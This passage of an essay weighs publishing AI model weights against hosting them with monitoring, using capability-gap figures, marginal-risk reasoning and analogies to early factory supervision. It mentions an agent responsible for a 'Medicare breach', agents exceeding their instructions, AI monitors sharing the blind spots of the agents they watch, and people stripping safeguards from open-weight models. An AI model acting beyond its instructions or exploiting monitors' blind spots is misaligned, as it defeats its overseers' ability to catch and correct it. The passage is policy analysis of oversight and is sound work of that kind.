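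Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own general index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, compares the hacking ability of hosted models with that of GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the 6-7 month gap in *The Epoch Brief* in October, before K3.1 Pro's weights were available. *How far behind are open models?* analyses 17 benchmarks, separating those with public questions from those with secret ones.

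| Measurement | Open-weight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, on release | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka, general ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, general ability, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, general ability, 2026 | The best at each date | 4 months on average |
| Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
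| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | Several | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | Several | 8–10 months |

The first two rows differ because time passed, not because K3.1 Pro got worse. Its gap will grow by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The difference between public and private tests suggests that public tests overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because some developers train on similar questions. All the figures also exclude models that companies have built but not released, so open-weight models are further behind the strongest existing systems than the figures show.

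A gap of several months is useful if defenders use the hosted model to find and repair flaws during that time, but it helps less with flaws discovered later. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) tested this on Firefox, whose developers publish the code for a repair before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from these repairs to the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Each new repair gives attackers another chance to do this before users update, however far GLM-5.3 is behind the best hosted model.

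### Marginal risk

Much of the argument about publishing weights turns on what to compare it with. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do with other models, search engines and existing tools:

*marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it*

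Suppose criminals commit 1,000 successful break-ins a year before a model is released and 1,050 a year after. The release has added 50 break-ins, even if criminals used the model in all 1,050. If defenders also use the model to fix flaws that would have allowed 80 of those break-ins, the total falls to 970. That is 30 fewer than before the release, so the marginal risk is negative.

Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had not made this comparison. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which downloadable image models had made much easier to produce. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used a similar test in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open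 weights or to rule out restrictions later, and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act on it.

Both judgements were made before open-weight models could build attacks like those on Firefox. The method is still useful, but the 2024 conclusion about software flaws can't be relied on without new evidence.

How much releasing K3.1 Pro's weights could help attackers depends on which other models they can use. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's hacking test, so withholding K3.1 Pro might have changed little. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that the best hosted models were still ahead of K3.1 Pro. But an attacker whom Anthropic or OpenAI would soon ban cannot rely on their models, so a less capable open-weight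 model can still add to what that attacker can do.

The comparison with other open-weight models also has a weakness, because it can miss the combined effect of successive releases. If six releases each raise the number of break-ins by 5 per cent over the previous level, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though together they raise the number by 34 per cent.

### The case against publishing weights

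A developer can't undo the publication of a model's weights, but one that hosts a model can still publish it later. Suppose six months of hosted use would reveal a serious danger in one model out of fifty. Developers that waited would avoid publishing that model but would delay the other forty-nine. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm the dangerous model would do. Moonshot waited twelve days before publishing K3.1 Pro.

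Misuse of downloaded models is also largely invisible, so it is hard to learn from experience, as *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) shows. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a hosted model with exceptional hacking ability, and the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of it. Lambert, who favours open models, later argued that GLM-5.3 had reached that level of ability and that little had changed more than a month after its release.

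A wave of newly disclosed flaws in widely used software followed, and people called it Black October. Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous. He conceded that calling the likely outcome "fine" understated what it would take to make software safe again.

Neither the quiet month nor the wave is conclusive. Break-ins can take months to be discovered, and a rise in disclosures may partly reflect defenders using AI to find and fix flaws. No company has a record of what people did with GLM-5.3 on their own machines, whereas an operator with logs could at least have counted the attempts it saw.

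### The case for publishing weights

The same lack of oversight makes open weights valuable to honest users. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. It can also keep using the exact version it tested, even if the developer stops supporting it.

Researchers can examine the model's internal workings, repeat an experiment on an unchanged copy and publish the results without the developer's permission. The British and American institutes could run only selected tests on K3 while Moonshot hosted it. Once the weights were public, anyone with enough computing power could run the other tests, including ones Moonshot might not have welcomed.

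Open-weight models also tend to be cheaper, because several companies can compete to host the same one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open-weight model was three points behind the leading hosted one on a general index, at 60 per cent of the price. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, campaigns for open technology, but its price comparison is easy to check against published price lists. AsiaOne also reports Moonshot's argument that open-weight models help more organisations secure their own software, including old systems that nobody else examines.

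The broadest argument for open weights is that they limit model operators' power over users. If most people came to depend on a few hosted models, the operators could see what people asked, change the answers for everyone at once, and cut off a person, a company or a whole country. A government could order them to do any of these things. Better monitoring of misuse would add to this power, because records used to identify criminals can also be used to identify dissidents. Once weights are public, no single company can watch everyone who uses the model or take it away from them.

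Mozilla gives examples of people who have benefited from this independence. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market. Farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to diagnose disease in cassava leaves where there is no signal.

The argument is stronger for small models than for one the size of K3.1 Pro, which most people can use only through a host. They can change hosts if one cuts them off, but they still have to trust a host with their prompts. Publishing weights also does little to spread the ability to build the next model. The computing power needed remains concentrated, and users who depend on Moonshot for improvements will lose that source if it stops publishing them.

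American companies' use of Chinese models has made this dependence a political issue. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the practice, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor among the users, called the trend a security risk, and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

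Unlike the operator of a hosted Chinese service, Moonshot cannot read the prompts or switch off the model when an American company runs the weights on its own computers. The remaining worries are that the model may have hidden faults and that the company will rely on a foreign supplier to replace it. The chairs recommended that the United States build more open-weight models of its own, not that companies use only hosted ones. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model is about three months behind K3.1 Pro.

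## How far the factory cases apply to AI oversight

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see how people use it, much as a merchant who gave out wool could not watch the spinning. A company that hosts a model can see more of how it is used, somewhat as a mill owner could watch the work. Several writers have compared AI or computing with the early factories, but mostly to discuss jobs and the treatment of workers.

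Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, point out that handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820 while the cotton industry grew. They warn that AI could also raise output without raising pay, and that cheaper monitoring could shift power from workers to employers. Whittaker, in *Origin Stories*, connects the origins of computing with Charles Babbage's theories about dividing and watching factory work, and traces those theories to slave plantations. De Stefano (2025) applies Marglin's question of what bosses do to software that manages employees. *Big Tech is Like the Sharecropping System* (2026) compares delivery platforms with putting-out merchants, because the worker owns the bicycle but the platform controls access to the customers.

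Anderson (2026) comes closest to comparing hosted and local AI. *The Great Recentralization* calls the move of computing from personal machines to data centres the biggest change in people's relationship to machines since factories displaced artisans. But its main historical parallel is the enclosure of common land, and it does not discuss why factories won. None of these writers applies the dispute over that question to the choice between hosted and open-weight models, so applying it there is an argument by analogy, not an established view.

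### Who stands for the worker?

One possible comparison treats the user as the worker. The operator of a hosted model then resembles a factory overseer, because it can watch each request as it arrives, and a person who downloads the weights resembles someone working at home. On this reading, publishing the weights ends the supervision. The comparison is loose, because users choose their own tasks and often pay the operator. They are more like knitters who rented their frames than mill hands.

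The other way is to treat the model as the worker. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can record everything the model does. This moves supervision from the developer to the hospital, whereas the early factories moved it from the head of the household to the mill owner. Publishing the weights divides oversight among thousands of supervisors, some more careful than others. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by a supporter of open weights, similarly says that open weights unbundle control.

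The choice between hosted and open-weight models may matter less on this second reading. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cover misuse and accidents but not the risk of people losing control of AI systems, and they say there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse. Some of them work for Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models and so benefits from that conclusion. The Medicare breach is at least consistent with their claim, because the agent responsible belonged to OpenAI, which had the records but did not read them in time.

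A small supervisor can still do damage that a large one would avoid. Tse and colleagues report that training a model further on ordinary, harmless data can weaken its safeguards by accident.

Whoever runs the models will need software to watch them, because agents are too fast and too numerous for people to follow. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers using other AI agents as monitors, but warns that they are prone to the same failures as the agents they watch. Monitoring only identifies problems, so someone still has to act on them. The AI company TinyFish compares such monitors with the inspectors at the Hawthorne Works, an American factory that by the 1920s had over 5,000 inspectors among its 40,000 workers. Software should cost much less than having one employee in eight check the others' work, but a monitor built from the same model as the agent may miss the same mistakes.

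The two readings suggest different policies. A government worried about criminals using AI has reason to care whose computers the model runs on. If it is worried about agents exceeding their instructions, it should care more about whether the people running those agents keep records and read them.

### Where each kind of model fits

Langlois sorted workplaces by whether workers were together or dispersed, and by whether the employer watched the work or judged only the product. AI users are nearly always dispersed, so the closest equivalent to a shared workplace is computing done on one company's machines.

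| | One company's machines | Many owners' machines |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside can watch the use | Hosted model with stored records (factory) | Open-weight model with checks built into the chips (proposed) |
| Outsiders see mainly the results | Hosting without stored records (workshop) | Open-weight model on the user's own computers (putting-out) |

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone, is an example of hosting without stored records. According to Anderson, it keeps nothing after answering, gives no one privileged access while it runs, and separates each request from its sender's identity. Apple therefore resembles the owner of a knitting shop, who supplied the machines but did not watch the knitters. Other operators offer some business customers zero data retention, which falls between the workshop and the factory because automated checks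 can still run.

AI models that customers customise but the developer hosts resemble inside contracting, in which a contractor ran his own team on the mill owner's machines. Lawfare notes that OpenAI lets customers train its models further without giving customers the weights. OpenAI can then forbid certain material, but customers have to put their data on its servers.

Open weights give a developer even less oversight than putting-out gave a merchant, who at least got the yarn back and could measure it. Moonshot gets nothing back from someone who runs Kimi K3.1 Pro privately, and other people may learn of a harmful use only when they find the damage. A company that rents cloud computers to run the model is more like a Coventry ribbon weaver who hired steam power. In both cases, the supplier can cut off the service but does not normally see what the customer is doing with it.

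*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine safety, and proposes hardware controls instead. Special processors would verify compliance with rules wherever a model ran, which would fill the empty cell in Langlois's table. The paper acknowledges that the company or country controlling these processors could gain great power, so it calls for open verification standards. Even with open standards, the checks would extend supervision to users' own premises, as the cameras did for home typists in Chennai.

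The same weights can appear in three of the four cells because one company may host K3.1 Pro and store every request, another may host it and store none, and a third may run it for its own staff. The term "open-weight" describes only what people are free to do with the weights, so it doesn't indicate how closely anyone monitors their use.

It also gives little indication of who controls the next model. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that open weights become a true commons only if people also govern the data, computing power, documentation and energy collectively. The Yorkshire clothiers who jointly owned their mills fit that idea better than a family with a spinning jenny.

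### When rivals overlook misuse

Yorkshire's voluntary inspection of worsted yarn collapsed because manufacturers could attract spinners by ignoring short hanks. AI operators face a similar temptation to relax their checks if strict ones drive customers to a competitor. They may have even less reason to resist it. A manufacturer who accepted short hanks paid more for his yarn, whereas an operator that overlooks a swindler bears little of the victim's loss unless the law or bad publicity forces it to.

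But Yorkshire's manufacturers were desperate for spinners, including dishonest ones, whereas an AI operator does not need swindlers as customers. It mainly risks losing honest people whose requests it blocks by mistake. More accurate classifiers would therefore reduce the pressure to be lenient. The manufacturers had no such remedy, because catching more cheats would have offended the workers they needed.

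Inspection survived in East Anglia because the weaving firms that bought the yarn insisted on it. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* describes a scenario in which insurers, public buyers and medical licensing bodies put similar pressure on AI companies. They would have a strong interest in whether a model gives doctors bad advice, but less in whether it helps someone rob a stranger.

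The Worsted Act of 1777 dealt with lenient manufacturers by putting every spinner in three counties under the same inspectors. A law could likewise bind every operator of a hosted model, but users could avoid it by downloading a model, which is much easier than giving up a trade. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The worsted case supports common rules for operators but offers no remedy for misuse of downloaded models.

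### Protection from copying

Arkwright's thousand-spindle licences may have been meant to stop people copying the water frame at home. AI operators also have a commercial reason to prevent copying, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence when they say they withhold weights for safety. Companies that publish weights have their own interests too. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) argues that self-interest on all sides has taken over the debate.

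A commercial motive does not make the safety argument wrong. After Arkwright lost his patent in 1785, manufacturers were free to build small frames but kept building mills. The nearest equivalent for AI is what people do once a model's weights are public, and most people still need someone else to host the largest ones.

Size is keeping the largest models in data centres without any licensing requirement, just as it drove the larger jennies out of cottages. According to Anderson's figures, a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, which sells for $2,500 to $4,000, can comfortably run a compressed model with 30 billion weights. A Mac Studio costing about $9,500 can hold DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights, but produces only about six tokens a second. K3.1 Pro is four times as big as DeepSeek V3.

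Small models, however, are improving quickly. A researcher's blog post, *small personalized language models as a meaningful step*, cites an index that rates Qwen3.6 35B-A3B about level with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a hosted model. Its 35 billion weights take up about 17.5 gigabytes at half a byte each, so they would fit on the same graphics card. Bigger machines displaced the cottage jenny because they made yarn more cheaply, but small AI models could remain in use at home if they become good enough for most tasks, even while the strongest models are too large to run there.

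### Inspecting the owner

The Factory Act of 1833 suggests that hosting has an advantage besides making users easier to watch. When a few companies run the leading models, a government knows whom to inspect. It could place evaluators inside those companies, as Amodei proposes, or require the companies to report incidents. But nobody has a list of everyone running an open-weight model. Parliament got lists of outworkers from their employers after 1891, whereas the developer of an open-weight model does not know who has copies of its files.

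Data centres, like the mills, are easy to find, but that helps only if independent inspectors have the power to enter and rules they can check. A factory inspector could see a child standing at a machine. Racks of computers look the same whatever the models are doing, so an AI inspector would depend even more on the operator's records. Hosting without stored records, the arrangement that best protects users from the operator, would therefore make it harder for anyone else to check how the operator's models behaved.

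Open weights allow a different kind of inspection. As Tse and colleagues point out, outside researchers can attack the model with the same tools that criminals would use. But the researchers are inspecting the product, not the conduct of the company that made it or of the people using it.

A government that can easily inspect an operator can also easily use it for surveillance. Anderson writes that American police can generally get stored prompts with a subpoena. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 officers and 170,000 informers for 17 million people, and still could not read and index everything they collected. A language model could do that reading and indexing for almost nothing. As with the worsted and factory inspectors, much depends on whom the people with access answer to. Cosmos Institute similarly argues that people stay free when those in power must answer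 to more than one authority, whether or not power is concentrated.

Relying on one operator can also harm businesses when nobody intends any abuse. Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* describes a hosted model that became unavailable without warning because its provider could not comply selectively with a set of controls. Access returned on 1 July 2026, the day after the controls ended. Businesses running their own copies of an open-weight model would have avoided this, although Armilla notes they might still have relied on cloud companies, restricted chips or outside security updates.

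### Why hosted models lead

Hosting a model lets its operator monitor users, but it also brings in revenue, spreads the cost of expensive chips over many customers, lets the operator correct faults quickly, and hinders copying. Because these advantages come together, an operator's success does not show how much each one contributed. The same problem arose with mills that had both new machines and overseers. So although the most capable models available are hosted, this does not show that monitoring users prevents harm. The popularity of cheap open-weight models does not show that monitoring is worthless, either.

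Langlois argues that technology and organisation "coevolve", and that an arrangement survives when it works well enough in its surroundings, even if a better one is possible. Hosted models have developed while chips were scarce and investors were willing to pay for data centres. If either condition changed, a different arrangement might do better.

Competition is also a poorer guide to which practices work in AI oversight than it was in the cotton trade. When a weaver was idle, the mill owner lost money, so the spread of discipline through competing mills was good evidence that it was profitable. AI oversight is partly meant to protect third parties, and an operator earns little by protecting them. Effective checks might therefore fail to spread, and useless ones might survive because customers never notice the difference.

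A better test would compare the same model with and without monitoring. Several companies can host K3.1 Pro, so researchers could compare the hosts that screen requests with those that don't. But people who planned to misuse the model would presumably choose a host that didn't screen, which would exaggerate the effect of screening. An operator could avoid this by randomly varying how strictly it checks each account, although it might be unwilling to relax its checks for anyone.

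### Copies, pay and the scale of monitoring

Model weights, unlike spinning machines, cost almost nothing to copy, and the copies cannot be recalled. Arkwright's imitators needed timber, metal and a skilled builder for every frame, and rioters who smashed a jenny had destroyed it for good. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could withdraw an update that made ChatGPT's model flatter users, but could not withdraw the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

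The factory cases are a poor guide to publishing a model's weights, which can't be undone, because a merchant who lost money on a workshop could go back to giving out work to people at home.

Another difference is that mills paid people more for accepting discipline, while most users of hosted models get only access to a better model in return for being watched, and many pay for that access. Security teams that prove their identity to OpenAI are a closer match, because they accept more scrutiny in return for stronger model abilities. Clark's idea that workers wanted discipline for their own good has almost no equivalent. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax form gains nothing from having that question screened, though he may benefit when the operator stops somebody else from defrauding him.

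Software can also watch far more people than a mill foreman could. The New York Review of Books reports that about 6 million American workers were under some form of video or audio monitoring in 1987, and that employers were tracking about 20 million electronically by 1994. No manager could have reviewed all of those recordings, but a classifier can check every request to an AI model. This helps an operator find a pattern spread over thousands of accounts, but it also removes the privacy people had because nobody had time to look.

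### When would monitoring be worth its costs?

Whether a developer should host a new model with monitoring or publish its weights depends partly on where the people it blocks go next. Suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts with the model. If the weights are public, nobody blocks any of them. If the developer hosts the model, it blocks 800, but half of those 800 move to another company's open-weight model, which does 70 per cent as much harm. All these figures are invented. The harm that monitoring prevents, measured in attempts, is

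*800 − (400 × 0.7) = 520*

If the operator blocks *B* attempts and a share *s* of them move elsewhere, each doing a fraction *h* of the original harm, monitoring prevents as much harm as *B(1 − sh)* of the original attempts would have done.

The share of people who switch is hard to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but that highly motivated people are a concern. Tse and colleagues add that running and altering the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. The people most likely to switch may also be the most dangerous, so the average may be misleading. Suppose 80 of the 800 blocked attempts would each have done ten times the usual harm. If the people behind all 80 switch, along with those behind 320 ordinary attempts, half have still switched, but monitoring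 prevents only 48 per cent of the harm in the blocked attempts, compared with 65 per cent before.

The relative harm of the other model depends on the subject. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading hosted model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. If harm followed test scores, 70 per cent would be much too low for biology. That figure may be closer to correct for hacking, where open-weight models were recently six or seven months behind.

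Monitoring also does harm, which can be measured in the same unit, the harm done by one ordinary successful attempt. Suppose the operator wrongly blocks 40,000 honest requests, each doing 1/500 of a unit of harm, for a total of 80. A million users each lose privacy worth 1/10,000 of a unit, which adds 100. There is also a 1 per cent chance that the operator, or a government using its records, will abuse its power and do 10,000 units of harm, which adds an expected 100. Subtracting the total of 280 leaves a balance of 240 in favour of hosting.

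| Change to the assumptions | Harm prevented | Costs | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 520 | 280 | +240 |
| 80 per cent switch, to a model that does 90 per cent as much harm | 224 | 280 | −56 |
| The operator blocks only 400 attempts | 260 | 280 | −20 |
| The chance of serious abuse is 4 per cent | 520 | 580 | −60 |

The result depends much more on the chance of serious abuse than on what happens to blocked attempts. If half of them moved to the other model, and it were just as harmful, the balance would still be 120 units in favour of hosting. If nothing else changed, about 93 per cent would have to move before publishing became the better choice. But a rise in the chance of serious abuse from 1 per cent to 3.4 per cent would cancel hosting's whole advantage, and nobody knows that probability to within a few percentage points. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of publishing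 the weights, such as independent research and offline use. If these were worth more than 240 units, the developer should publish.

Other companies' open-weight models affect both sides of this calculation. Criminals can switch to them, but so can honest users whose requests the operator wrongly blocks and people who no longer trust the operator. If no such models existed, monitoring would prevent the full 800 units of harm. However, abuse by the operator would probably be worse because users could not leave so easily. Yorkshire's spinners lost much the same protection under the Worsted Act. If the expected harm from abuse rose from 100 units to more than 380, the net benefit of monitoring would be smaller than it is with open-weight models available.
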